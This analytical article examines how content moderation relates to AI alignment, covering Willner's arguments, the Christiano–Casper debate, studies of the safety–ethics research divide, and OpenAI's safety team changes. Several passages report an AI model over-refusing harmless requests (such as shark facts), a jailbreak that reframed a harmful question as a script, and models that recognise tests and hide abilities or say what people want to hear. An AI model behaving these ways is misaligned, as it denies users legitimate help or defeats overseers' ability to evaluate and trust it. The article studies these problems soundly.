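By March 2024 Willner was a fellow at Stanford. In *Moderating AI and Moderating with AI* (2024), Willner argued that alignment has inherited the main difficulty of content moderation. Willner thinks platforms moderate badly mostly because they lack the ability, whereas critics of social media usually blame greed, indifference or the wrong values. Choosing a rule is easier than applying it consistently to millions of posts.

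His examples come largely from Facebook. Almost everyone there already agreed that mothers should be able to post breastfeeding photographs, but it was hard to get moderators to distinguish them consistently from other nudity. When Facebook first outsourced nudity moderation to India, its rules listed things to remove and added anything else that was sexually explicit. The moderators followed the rule as they understood it and started removing pictures of people kissing and holding hands.

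Facebook asked twelve full-time employees, who had been doing the work for about a year, to classify child sexual abuse material independently. They agreed only about 40% of the time. Most people would expect this to be the easiest category to agree on, but Willner says agreement is lower in most other areas.

He does not explain how he counted agreement, and the method makes a large difference. If all twelve employees gave the same answer 40% of the time, each could still have given the usual answer in about 93% of cases, since 0.93 to the twelfth power is roughly 0.4, assuming their errors were independent. If he meant that any two employees agreed 40% of the time, they were far less consistent. They must also have had more than two categories to choose from, because splitting twelve people evenly between two labels still leaves 45% of the pairs in agreement. The example supports his point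 on either reading, but only the first suggests that the moderators were fairly competent.

### From a policy sentence to a refusal

Willner connects this to alignment through RLHF, because the people who rate a model's answers are also classifying content. For example, a policy writer might be thinking of assaults and murders when writing "Do not help with violence or describe it graphically."

A rater then has to apply the sentence to a question about how great white sharks hunt. One answer explains that the shark strikes a seal from below and bites it, and the other is a polite refusal. Some raters will think the policy has nothing to do with animals, while others will think it covers bloodshed and choose the refusal. Each rater records a preference, usually without the reasons for it, and the engineers receive a table of which answer won.

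Next, the engineers fit a reward model to the table. A common version assumes that raters prefer answer A to answer B with probability 1/(1 + e^−(a−b)), where a and b are the two answers' scores. If 60% of raters preferred the refusal, its score will be higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

Finally, the engineers train the chatbot to earn high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. In the standard formula, the odds of refusing rise by a factor of e^(0.41/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. With β at 0.1, a chatbot that initially refused half the time would then refuse about 98% of the time. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how training can turn a modest disagreement among raters into nearly uniform behaviour, with no sign to the user that the raters were divided.

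Willner says an early version of ChatGPT refused to give facts about sharks because OpenAI had taught it that violence was bad. He does not say at which step this went wrong. The raters may have read the rule too broadly, in which case better instructions would help. Or they may have rated violence between people consistently, and the model may then have extended the lesson to sharks. In that case, the engineers would need to add examples about animals or change the training.

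### Using GPT-4 as a moderator

Willner believes language models can also relieve the problem. When GPT-4 became available inside OpenAI in August 2022, he and some engineers gave it a written policy and asked it to classify content. Within a week or two, he says, its decisions matched his more than 90% of the time. Older classifiers are trained to imitate past human decisions and may need tens of thousands of new examples when a rule changes. GPT-4 worked directly from the written rule, so Willner could change a sentence and see the effect at once. Using it would also avoid the boredom, trauma and departures after a few months that are common among contract moderators.

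The gap between GPT-4's 90% and the twelve employees' 40% is less impressive than it first looks. GPT-4 had to agree with only one person, who knew the policy intimately and could rewrite it whenever the model misapplied it. The score also depends on the mix of content, and Willner says that much of what moderators review breaks no rule. If nine in ten items in a test were harmless, a program that labeled everything harmless would score 90%. Willner does not give the mix, so his figure is a promising firsthand result, but it can't replace a controlled comparison.

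After the talk, a law professor from the University of Toronto raised a deeper objection. Lawyers also apply broad rules to particular cases, the professor said, and they find value judgements at every stage. The professor suggested that there may be no correct answer for a moderator to reach. A court settles the question for a time, and people accept the result if they think the process is legitimate. Willner conceded that values and implementation cannot be fully separated, but maintained that carrying out instructions, whatever they are, still takes a technical skill that platforms lack.

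Willner's concession weakens the argument somewhat. Two people who disagree about a photograph may have misread the same rule, or they may disagree about what the rule should protect. A model that always gives the same answer removes the inconsistency in both cases, but in the second it does so by enforcing one side's view. Willner seems aware of this, since he expects people to fight more about values once machines can enforce them reliably.

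### What better labels would not catch

Willner's account fits a model that learns from human labels and makes visible mistakes, as GPT-4 often did in testing. Nathan Labenz, host of The Cognitive Revolution and a volunteer tester, recalls a version that was supposed to refuse harmful requests. It refused when he asked how to kill as many people as possible, but complied when he wrote the same question as a script in which a human speaks to an AI. Adler agrees that the refusals were very brittle. A moderator would recognise the script as evasion and add the format to the list of things to catch.

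The argument applies less well to a model that behaves properly only while somebody is checking. Adler mentions in his essay that some models already recognise tests and hide their abilities. Suppose one model always refuses dangerous requests and another refuses them only when it detects a test. Their answers during the test would be identical, so twelve raters in perfect agreement would give them identical labels, and so would GPT-4. To tell the two models apart, the researcher needs other evidence, perhaps from their internal workings or from situations they do not recognise as tests.

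Willner's use of a model's explanations shows a related gap. If GPT-4 misclassifies a post, he asks it why and uses the reply to improve the policy. He does not much care whether the reply describes what really happened inside the model, because he can check whether the new wording works. A researcher who suspects that a model is concealing something needs to know whether its explanation is true. Willner said that he was not dismissing such longer-term worries. He was describing the methods in use at the time, and his argument is strongest when limited to them.

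Willner was less cautious about regulators, who he thought had focused too much on long-term questions and the risk of biological weapons, and too little on abuses that nearly everyone condemns, above all the use of open-source image models to make sexual images of children. A company's trust-and-safety team cannot close the account of somebody who runs such a model at home, which is a good reason to want regulators involved. But this doesn't mean regulators should have spent less time on biological weapons, and Willner offered no evidence that one concern had displaced the other. Hao made a similar complaint to Hendrix about the American executive order on AI. She thought it combined sound ideas about testing and discrimination with measures driven by existential risk, and she blamed officials for relying too heavily on AI companies for advice.

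### Willner and Markov

While still at OpenAI, Willner gave a joint interview with his colleague Todor Markov. The Integrity Institute's programme notes, *GPT4*, describe Markov as a deep learning researcher with a master's degree in statistics who built moderation tools for ChatGPT and GPT-4. They discussed the testing of GPT-4 before its release, their favourite ways users had got round its rules, and what AI companies and social media platforms could learn from each other. Willner brought experience of writing rules to the discussion, while Markov could build systems that apply them.

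The division of labour had started to become less clear by then. In his later talk, Willner advised people entering trust and safety to learn roughly how models work, though not how to build them. He also thought that a person who could write clear instructions for thousands of contractors could write them for a model. In both cases the writer has to avoid rules that depend on something the reader cannot see, such as a user's intent in uploading a picture. But he found testing a chatbot unfamiliar, because it involves persuading or bullying the chatbot over many messages, and social media had nothing quite like that.

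Sahar Massachi, who co-founded the Integrity Institute and joined the interview as a guest host, concluded that both men did "integrity work", as many people in trust and safety call their field. In the Integrity Institute's *What Does the Trust & Safety Team at OpenAI do?*, he lists what their work had in common with his profession, such as making trade-offs and designing for users who will try to cheat. Some of the work was mundane, such as stopping OpenAI's image generator DALL-E from producing pictures of penises on the day it launched. Massachi argues that alignment is integrity work too, because it is also about structure, trade-offs and incentives.

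That definition is broad enough to include much of economics and most of management. Massachi also runs an organisation for integrity workers, which gives him a reason to define the field broadly. His narrower observation is better supported, since Markov and Willner clearly worked on the same problem with different training. But Markov was building moderation tools. A researcher who studied whether a model might deceive its supervisors would have had less in common with Willner, and might have found it harder to recognise the job as integrity work.

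## The dispute over whether inoffensive chatbots count as alignment

Early versions of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, refused some harmless requests along with the harmful ones. OpenAI had trained the model with RLHF, a method from alignment research, so people who found it prudish could easily conclude that alignment meant making chatbots polite. Paul Christiano, who had helped develop RLHF, thought it would be dangerous for the public to believe this.

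### Christiano's argument

Christiano defined alignment as the technical problem of building AI systems that try to do what their designers want. What the designers want is a separate question. One company may want a chatbot that writes erotica and another may want one that avoids politics, and a solution to alignment would let both build what they want. Customers could choose between the chatbots, and legislators could restrict either. Christiano had opinions about such choices, but he did not think it was an alignment researcher's job to campaign for those opinions.

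His one exception was that he wanted developers not to deploy any system with a significant risk of killing everyone. He put the total risk of an irreversible catastrophe at around 10–20%.

Existing models already do things their designers did not want, so researchers like him can try out alignment techniques on them. He was especially interested in training them to be honest, which he expected to become harder once people could no longer check a system's claims. But companies were using alignment techniques to make their products extremely cautious. If the companies presented these products as the great success of alignment, users who disliked them might turn against the whole field, including the work meant to prevent a catastrophe.

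The evidence for such a backlash was thin. One commenter pointed to Stable Diffusion 2.0, an image generator that Stability AI had retrained on pictures without sexual content. Some annoyed users decided to train their own models, though the commenter knew of only one person who had bought hardware to do so and had heard rumours of another. These users wanted a model that did what they wanted, so they had not turned against alignment in Christiano's sense.

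Another objection was that alignment could give a few companies great cultural influence. If training costs are so high that only they can build the best models, and they share the same politics, customers cannot switch to a comparable chatbot with a different outlook. Christiano expected competition to limit this influence, and thought anyone who still objected should oppose AI development itself instead of hoping nobody could control AI. Developers also have cruder ways to change what a model says, so they would keep much of that influence without any alignment research.

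If Christiano is right, the work inside a company divides neatly between policy staff, who decide what a chatbot should refuse, and alignment researchers, who find ways to make it follow those decisions. But a single refusal, such as the one about sharks that Willner described, seldom shows whose work went wrong. If OpenAI wanted ChatGPT never to mention bloodshed, the model was aligned by Christiano's definition and the policy was silly. If OpenAI only wanted to stop it from helping with violence, the refusal was a small case of misalignment. Users could not tell which was the case, which may be why people so easily confused alignment with corporate policy.

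### Casper's reply

Stephen Casper, who worked mainly on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), agreed that companies might provoke a backlash. But he objected to the broader idea that work on existential safety is separate from AI's near-term uses, which he took to include not only chatbots but also self-driving cars, weapons, unemployment, bias and the misuse of image generators.

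He argued partly on moral grounds that harm short of extinction still matters, and that anyone altruistic should care about it, as they should about health or animal welfare.

He also expected useful lessons to carry over. Making self-driving cars reliable would require better ways of noticing and handling unfamiliar situations. Improving recommender systems, which choose what people see online, would require distinguishing what people truly want from what they seem to want. Laws on discriminatory AI or abusive image generators would have to define harm and give victims a way to seek redress. Casper thought the resulting bureaucracy might later obstruct a company that wanted to deploy something far more dangerous.

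Finally, he thought the field was making enemies of people who should have been its allies. Several outsiders had told him in the previous few months that its dismissive attitude made them hesitant to get involved. He called it "overwhelmingly clear" that neglect of near-term work caused more backlash than inoffensive chatbots did. His conversations are some evidence that dismissiveness drives away potential allies, but they can't establish which cause of backlash is bigger.

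One commenter drew the opposite conclusion, arguing that many people building AI regard campaigners against bias as scolds. Researchers worried about extinction would therefore have more influence with AI builders if they kept their distance from those campaigners, the commenter said. Casper was thinking mostly about AI governance, where a broad coalition helps, but a researcher trying to change how engineers train a model might need different allies.

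### Whether the same tools would work

Christiano replied that he agreed with Casper's most important claims. He wrote that some near-term work could well be a top priority for altruists, and that people using AI for present purposes were worth helping and learning from. But he wanted to be clear about the aims of his own organisation, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which was studying mechanistic anomaly detection, a way to find cases where a model's answer comes from an unusual internal process. He said outsiders who thought the purpose was to prevent car crashes would find many of ARC's technical choices strange, and trying to satisfy them would push the research in an unhealthy direction. Others might support the work because of the same misunderstanding, and he thought winning support that way was "kind of dishonest".

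ARC was particularly concerned about two failures. In one, an AI system answers questions by predicting what a person would say instead of reporting what is true. This is dangerous if the system can fool people permanently, but it is unlikely to be serious for self-driving cars, because engineers can find out what was really on the road. In the other, a system detects that people are testing it and behaves differently once it judges that it can act freely.

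Casper was surprised by the suggestion that a tool for detecting these failures would be useless today. He argued that any misaligned model does bad things on some inputs, so a tool that finds well-hidden faults should find ordinary ones too. Another commenter replied that self-driving cars crash because they can't drive perfectly, not because they choose not to, so a lie detector wouldn't help. Casper thought the technique behind such a detector could have other uses, but he accepted that refining it for one application is different from improving it in general.

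Christiano in turn accepted that adversarial testing, in which researchers search for inputs that make a model fail, might be useful for both present and future systems. Their remaining disagreement about tools was fairly narrow, and experiments could help settle it. They disagreed more about law. Casper hoped to build rules for catastrophic risk partly out of rules on weapons or discrimination, while Christiano thought the two would be extremely different.

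A fraudster who behaves well while the company is watching is perhaps a better comparison than a self-driving car, because that behavior is much closer to ARC's second failure. Trust-and-safety investigators regularly look for such people by comparing accounts over time. Alignment researchers might learn from that, although they can also run the same model thousands of times and examine its internals.

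### Alignment as product development

Jessica Dai, in The Gradient's *The Artificiality of Alignment*, thought that much of what companies called alignment was product development. She argued that Christiano's definition of alignment makes the problem look solvable by assuming that a person's intentions are known and undisputed, and that it offers no protection if those intentions are bad. She compared RLHF to the focus groups that companies have long used to design products. OpenAI and Anthropic trained their chatbots to be helpful, harmless and honest. Dai considered these reasonable aims for a chatbot but doubted that they would prevent a catastrophe.

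Dai also argued that these methods produce a chatbot that sounds good, which is easier than producing one that is good. She asked ChatGPT and Claude to describe a female Asian student whose name began with M. Both named her Mei and made her shy and studious, which is a stereotype even though neither used a slur. Two replies prove little about either model, but alignment researchers share the general worry. Christiano feared an extreme version of Dai's chatbot, a system that says what a person would say whether or not it is true.

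Her suspicion of the companies' motives is harder to assess. She found it "a bit too coincidental" that the main research directions were so well suited to building better products, though she did not claim that the methods would never reduce harm. A technique can both help sell chatbots and make them less dangerous, so its commercial value is not evidence of whether it improves safety.

Christiano feared that companies would make chatbots too cautious, while Dai thought they had strong reasons to put as few limits as possible on general-purpose models, just as social media platforms do the bare minimum of content moderation to protect revenue. Trust-and-safety staff know both pressures, since a company can lose advertisers if it permits too much and users if it forbids too much.

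### Arguments over the names

Both "safety" and "alignment" had changed meaning before ChatGPT came out. The computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote of "the value alignment problem" in November 2014, according to *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety?*, a forum post on the history of the term. Yudkowsky adopted the term in 2015 and Christiano used it in 2016, although he then preferred to call the problem he worked on "AI control". "AI alignment" took off in 2018, when a newsletter and a research forum put it in their names.

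*Alignment and safety part one*, by a founding research director of UK AISI, the British government's AI safety institute, describes how the use of "AI safety" changed. People worried about extinction adopted the term around 2015, the author says, to make their concern respectable by grouping it with problems such as self-driving car crashes. Researchers who did not work on extinction then used the term too, so others popularised "existential safety" to recover the narrower meaning. More recently a researcher told the author, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff", though the author thinks the researcher might have said the opposite five years earlier. In *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, the same author calls "alignment" a dangerous word because people now use it in several ways besides its original meaning of making an AI system safe to trust with decisions.

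Some researchers tried a name that could not be confused with politeness. In March 2023, MIRI (2023), the research institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, published a post on its website about a class of "AI notkilleveryoneism (alignment) problem", with the older term in brackets as an explanation. Yudkowsky promoted the new name, which would make it harder for a company to present a chatbot's refusal to swear as progress on the problem.

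The name never became standard. It seems too informal for professional use, and it suggests that misaligned AI would kill everyone, which some people worried about AI don't believe. But the old names also had problems. One forum user noted that "AI safety" overlapped with "community safety", an existing term for work such as dealing with harassment. Trust-and-safety staff do that work, so someone who says they work on AI safety might study deception in models or ban harassers.

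The word "safety" later faced a backlash similar to the one Christiano had feared for "alignment". According to *Alignment and safety part one*, the Trump administration and technology interests linked "AI safety" with "wokeness" and used the link to dismiss concerns about both unemployment and extinction. Reducing racial and gender bias had been a major goal of early safety work on language models, which made the attack easier. Some people in the field rebranded their work as "AI security".

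Critics of the narrow meaning objected instead that it leaves out some harms. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, pointed out that if "safety" means only preventing extinction, biased AI in policing is apparently not a safety matter for the people it affects. They also thought "misalignment" could be a euphemism for an unfair decision about somebody's job or credit. Snoswell (2023), in *What is 'AI alignment'?*, argued that thinking of safety as alignment misses bias, labour exploitation and misuse. Misuse is the main subject of trust and safety, so on this view a narrow definition also leaves out the work of the company's own enforcement staff.

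The definition matters because companies attach duties to it. Silva (2026) observes in *Whose Safety?* that the safety frameworks of leading AI developers mostly set thresholds for weapons, hacking and loss of control. A model that crosses one triggers extra precautions. Most frameworks have no such threshold for racial discrimination, although Silva notes that Nvidia's and Cohere's do cover discrimination.

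### How separate the researchers are

Bristow and colleagues warned that the two camps, ethics and alignment, are stereotypes, and that many people disagree with both or hold views from each. Studies of published research give some idea of how closely researchers fit these stereotypes.

Roytburg and Miller, whose 83.1% figure is the best-known measure of the divide between AI safety and AI ethics, started with 102,329 conference papers. They searched these for 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking", and 102 ethics terms, such as "algorithmic bias". The search let in many irrelevant papers, so they had a language model remove those not mainly about either field, which left 6,442. A paper's score was the share of its matched terms that were safety terms, so a paper with three safety terms and one ethics term would score 0.75. Papers that scored exactly 1 counted as purely safety and those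 that scored exactly 0 as purely ethics, while 9.5% fell in between. Authors' scores were based on those of their papers.

Roytburg and Miller then built a network that linked any two authors who had written a paper together, leaving out people with only one paper. The 83.1% is the share of links that connect people in the same community. If the two communities were the same size and people chose co-authors at random, it would be about 50%.

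Part of this gap comes from the method. Co-authors share at least one paper, which counts towards both their scores, so writing together makes them look more alike. Roytburg and Miller compared their result with networks whose labels were shuffled at random. But shuffling also removes the effect of shared papers, so the comparison cannot show how much of the gap that effect explains.

Their other measurements suggest a milder divide. Five or fewer co-authorship links connected 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% when the labels were random. But only 15.0% of ethics–ethics pairs were that close, so an ethics author was slightly more likely to be within five links of a given safety author than of another ethics author. Within seven links, the difference between cross-group and same-group pairs was no longer statistically significant.

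Contact between the communities depends on a few people. The best-connected 1% of authors, about 46 people, accounted for 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics. Removing the 200 best-connected authors raised the share of collaborations within one community from 83.1% to 89.7%. But the 1% still accounted for 52.9% of the paths when the labels were random, so most of this dependence probably arises because a few AI researchers write with very many others, whatever the subject.

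Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared what AI ethics and AI safety researchers study rather than who they write with. They collected 1,775 ethics papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 safety papers, including preprints, from an existing collection and from 35 labs and individual researchers. A language model scored each paper from 1 to 4 on how seriously it engaged with the other field, and again on how far it combined the two fields' ideas. Of all the papers, 95.4% scored low on both scales.

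Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call this "disengagement" and describe it as deliberate refusal, which seems too strong. A paper on how a robot can explore a room without breaking anything may never mention AI ethics because ethics isn't relevant to its topic. The scores are also somewhat uncertain, since the researchers' own scores agreed only moderately with the model's until they read the model's explanations and changed some of their judgements.

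Of the remaining 163 papers, 72 placed the two fields' concerns side by side without much argument, 59 engaged with the other field and tried to combine the two, and 32 rejected the other field's position. Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to reject the other side.

The fields share more problems than one might expect from these numbers. Both study how to explain a model's decisions, whether benchmarks measure what people think they measure, how to teach a model human values, and how to stop people from tricking a model into breaking its rules (jailbreaking). Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh argue that researchers could work on such problems together even if their communities and philosophies remain separate. However, none of the 59 papers that tried to combine the fields dealt with technical robustness, or resistance to attack, whereas about a fifth of the disengaged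 papers did.

One of their proposals is that the two fields study how safeguards conflict and who is harmed when they do, because methods for reducing toxic language can make a model treat marginalised groups worse. Silva found several papers showing that toxicity classifiers and similar measures harm racialised users, especially speakers of African American English. The papers treated the harm as an ethics problem even though a safety measure had caused it. By Christiano's definition, it would also be misalignment if the developer had not intended it.

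Silva's own study used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences by title and abstract. Safety grew from 0.5% of papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, when it overtook ethics. Only 11% of safety papers mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers. But Silva did not count general references to harmful content or catastrophe, which must have lowered the figure for safety.

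In the same study, only 28 of 2,182 safety papers were mainly about control, deception by models, dangerous capabilities or biological risk, which complicates the idea that safety researchers write mainly about extinction. Almost three quarters dealt with interpretability, attacks on models or alignment training. However, a researcher may study interpretability out of fear of extinction without saying so in an abstract, and companies publish some of their work on catastrophic risk outside these conferences.

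### Trust-and-safety staff in the data

AI ethics authors are an imperfect stand-in for trust-and-safety staff, who seldom publish at these conferences. An enforcement analyst may have no objection to alignment research as a field but still resent the difference in pay or standing.

Trust-and-safety staff also rely on evidence from deployed systems, which supply most of what an enforcement team sees. Both academic fields rarely use this evidence. Silva found that 0.8% of safety papers and 4.8% of ethics papers drew on it.

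Roytburg and Miller's keyword lists split trust-and-safety topics between AI ethics and AI safety. "Content moderation", "hate speech" and "online harassment" are ethics terms, while "guardrails", "safety filters" and "AI misuse" are safety terms. A paper about safety filters that keep hate speech out of a chatbot's answers would match both lists and count as mixed.

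## OpenAI's division of safety teams by time horizon

In 2023 OpenAI divided much of its safety work among three teams according to how advanced the AI systems were. Safety Systems worked on models the company had released or was about to release. Preparedness looked for dangerous abilities in upcoming models, and Superalignment worked on controlling systems far more intelligent than people. The arrangement took shape between July and December, while the trust-and-safety team had no permanent head.

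### The three teams

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team on 5 July 2023. *Introducing Superalignment* said that AI much smarter than people could arrive within the decade, and that RLHF would fail on it because people could no longer judge its answers reliably. The team gave itself four years to solve the main technical problems of aligning such AI. It planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, and then run it with a very large amount of computing power. Before trusting this system, the researchers would use AI to help people check other AI, search automatically for bad behaviour, and deliberately train misaligned models to test whether their methods detected them.

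OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over the four years. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) reports that Jan Leike, who co-led the team, thought this was probably more than humanity had spent on alignment research so far. But the amount was fixed, so if OpenAI's total computing power grew tenfold, the promised amount would be only 2% of it.

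Preparedness followed in October. In *Frontier risk and preparedness*, OpenAI explained that it wanted the team to test whether future models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, persuade individuals unusually well, or copy themselves and survive without human help. Most of these are misuse risks, but Preparedness studied them by testing models before release instead of investigating users. OpenAI also held a public competition for ideas about catastrophic misuse. About 70% of entrants wrote about persuasion, including political influence, which trust-and-safety staff already investigate.

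In an update for the British government's AI Safety Summit that month, OpenAI (2023) described Safety Systems as existing work on deploying its best models safely.

| Team | AI systems it worked on | Main task | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Systems | Released or nearly released | Research and safeguards for deployment | Lilian Weng |
| Preparedness | Coming models | Tests and forecasts of dangerous abilities | Aleksander Mądry |
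| Superalignment | Systems much smarter than people | Methods of supervision and control | Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike |

Sutskever co-founded OpenAI and was its chief scientist, and Leike was already its head of alignment. Mądry came from MIT, where he directed the Center for Deployable Machine Learning, according to Verdict. Weng had joined OpenAI in 2018 after working as a data scientist and software engineer at Facebook and elsewhere, according to Rafieyan's *Lilian Weng, vice president of research and safety at OpenAI*. None of the three teams' leaders was a career moderator.

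OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) required the Preparedness team to gather recommendations from the other two teams and report to a Safety Advisory Group with members from across the company. The framework's risk ratings were also supposed to account for misuse that staff had observed, so a fraud or hacking case could in principle affect how the company assessed the next model's risk.

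### Where trust and safety went

After Willner left in July 2023, Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, ran trust and safety in the interim. OpenAI told The Verge that it wanted a "technically-skilled lead" to design and build systems for safe use, according to a copy of the article on Techyes. Willner was known for writing rules, so he might not have fitted that description.

The Information reported in *OpenAI Overhauls Content Moderation Efforts as Elections Loom* that by December the company appeared to have given up the search. Techyes' *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023) relays The Information's further claim that Safety Systems, Preparedness and Superalignment were replacing the trust-and-safety division. This can be only partly right, because most of the old alignment team had moved to Superalignment, and OpenAI had explicitly left work on current products and misuse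 to other staff.

Some of the division's technical work probably went to Safety Systems, but trust and safety remained a separate group. *Researcher, Safety Oversight*, an OpenAI advertisement for a Safety Systems job, lists trust and safety, along with legal and policy, among the teams the researcher will work with. Advertisements for trust-and-safety operations jobs at OpenAI placed this work under customer support, much further from the research organisation.

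The position of policy staff is harder to establish because OpenAI did not state in its 2023 announcements where the staff who wrote product policy reported. Safety Systems contained some policy researchers, including a group, described in OpenAI's *Researcher, Trustworthy AI*, that studied how the public could influence a model's values. In the summit update, OpenAI described at some length how it investigated abuse and improved its rules, but did not name the team that did this, although it named the other three teams.

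### Reasons to keep the teams apart

OpenAI explained in its announcements why it needed each team, but gave no general argument for keeping them separate. One possible reason is to protect long-term research from launch deadlines. A fault found three days before a launch will seem more urgent than a problem with a four-year deadline, so a manager responsible for both may keep moving researchers off long-term work to fix such faults.

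Launch pressure at OpenAI is fairly well documented. Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, cites sources who said that staff had nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o, a new version of GPT-4. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 launches, left in 2026 and complained that rushing from one launch to the next left too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. Both accounts concern people who worked close to launches. They make it plausible that a separate team would have more time to think, but nobody has measured whether Superalignment did.

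Separate teams also make it easier to hire and judge people with different skills. An investigator has to decide today whether to close an account, and a manager can check the decision within weeks. A researcher may spend a year on a method for supervising AI that turns out not to work, and still have done the job well. Preparedness needed people who could build good tests. Mądry told a US Senate forum that he wanted to replace hypothetical scenarios of catastrophe with measurements (*Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI*, 2023). OpenAI's job advertisements show that the skills differ, but specialists can still share a manager, as they do in a hospital.

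Recruitment is the best-documented benefit. OpenAI used the Superalignment announcement to appeal to machine-learning experts who had never worked on alignment, telling them that this was the time to switch. In *OpenAI's new Preparedness team is hiring*, a colleague of the team wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that it would be enormously valuable to hire excellent people who "really get AGI risk". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of the work people do.) Such readers would probably have been less interested in a general safety team that also handled spam. But a team identity built around AGI can also put off people who could have been useful to Preparedness, such as a police investigator who knew a lot about cybercrime but had never thought about AGI.

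### Leike's resignation

Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024. Leike wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and accused the company of investing too little computing power in controlling AI much smarter than people, as Axios reported in *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). Sam Altman, the chief executive, agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do.

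A little over ten months into the four-year plan, OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team and moved its work into the wider research organisation. The company told Axios that this integration had begun weeks earlier. If so, the resignations were not its only cause, and the loss of a separate team may have contributed to them, although Leike did not give that as a reason. John Schulman, another co-founder, took over Leike's responsibilities. The Decoder described him as the new head of Superalignment, but *OpenAI Dissolves High-Profile Safety Team After Chief Scientist Sutskever’s Exit* (2024), a Bloomberg story in Daily Maverick, says OpenAI did not keep the team as a standalone unit. Schulman may have taken over the work without a separate team to lead.

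Interconnects' *AI Safety Culture Confronts Capitalism*, a commentary on the departures, attributes OpenAI's failure to keep its promise on computing power to competition and the growing cost of AI. This explanation is plausible, but the commentary gives no figure for the computing power the team received. Leike was in a good position to know how much it received, though he was also a party to the dispute.

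Few of his colleagues could criticise the company so openly. According to The Decoder, former employees were under confidentiality agreements that put their shares, potentially worth millions, at risk. OpenAI replied that it had never cancelled the shares of anyone who refused to sign. Even so, the silence of others who left is weak evidence that they were satisfied.

Leike complained that products came before safety but did not mention trust-and-safety staff taking resources from his team. A company that denies computing power to a separate alignment team could just as easily deny it to a joint one, so his resignation is not strong evidence against separating the teams.

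### What separation may have cost

Two weeks after the resignations, several AI safety experts told The Information that it may have been a mistake to separate Superalignment from OpenAI's other researchers, partly because this can create an "us-versus-them" attitude. They were giving a general opinion about such teams, not a first-hand account of this one.

Conflict at OpenAI is better documented than its cause. Meyer reports that Murati often had to settle arguments between researchers who put safety first and the commercial staff. Dividing staff into separate teams may have made these arguments worse, but people on the same team can also disagree about how soon to release a model. No account of OpenAI appears to describe a comparable rivalry between Superalignment and trust and safety.

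Dividing safety work by time horizon can also create a ranking in which preventing human extinction seems more prestigious than preventing fraud. OpenAI assigned its chief scientist to Superalignment and publicly promised the team computing power, while trust and safety had an interim head who was also responsible for the company's technology. This difference could reflect such a ranking by executives, or just the fact that experiments on models need far more computing power than case reviews. Nobody has published evidence of how staff ranked one another's work.

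Dividing teams this way may also mean that long-term researchers learn too little from the people who use AI now. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI argued that if AI progresses continuously, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. On that view, it would be a mistake to assign future systems to a team that sees little of present ones. The counterargument is that some future dangers may give no warning. Users can report a chatbot's rude answer, but they may not notice when a system much cleverer than they are deceives them.

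Superalignment does not seem to have been badly isolated, since it planned from the outset to run many of its experiments on existing models. Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, says that researchers worried about AGI developed some of the most effective methods for stopping current models from using toxic language or writing malware. But teams can share methods without their staff working together. An alignment researcher might improve a chatbot's refusals without ever seeing how users get round them.

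### The later departures

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI until April 2024, estimated in an interview with Goldman that about 30 people had been working on AGI safety and that only about 16 were left by August. He made this count four months after leaving, and it depends on whom he included. He thought people had given up individually, not as part of a coordinated protest. He also thought many shared his fear that OpenAI was close to AGI and unprepared for it, but he could not speak for all of them.

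Goldman lists Todor Markov, a former colleague of Willner's who had built moderation tools, among the departing AGI safety researchers, so at least one person had worked on both sides of the division. Schulman also left and followed Leike to Anthropic. According to Kokotajlo, some of those who stayed moved to other teams where they could continue similar projects.

Preparedness also changed leaders. OpenAI moved Mądry to another job in July 2024. Rafieyan says Weng took over the team, while *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* names Joaquin Quiñonero Candela. Both could be true if he ran it and reported to her. Candela later stepped down to become, in his own words, an intern on a team applying AI to healthcare. By December 2025, Preparedness was part of Safety Systems and OpenAI was advertising for a new head of Preparedness, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

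Miles Brundage's job at OpenAI narrowed before he resigned in October 2024. He first worked on safety testing methods and current AI policy, and later only on preparing for AGI, as head of the AGI Readiness team. Meyer suggests that senior hires from government and politics had taken over some of his near-term policy work. Brundage said he left because of limits on what he could publish and because he wanted to be more independent. OpenAI then disbanded his team and moved its staff to other teams.

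Brundage's case suggests a danger in dividing people by time horizon. An employee who works only on AGI may do more important work than one who advises on next month's product launch, but colleagues will notice if the launch advice stops and may have no immediate need for the AGI work.

OpenAI created the mission alignment team in September 2024 for an even broader purpose, to promote the company's stated mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. Despite its name, the team did not replace Superalignment. OpenAI disbanded it in early 2026 and moved its seven employees to other teams, as Platformer reported in *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Its leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist". Mint's *Who is David Robinson?* lists him, too, among people who left OpenAI in 2026.

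### Who leads safety in late 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety and research teams under one executive. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, the new vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, who had succeeded Weng as head of Safety Systems in 2024, was leaving, and Saachi Jain became interim head. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, counts this as the second time in under two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research leader.

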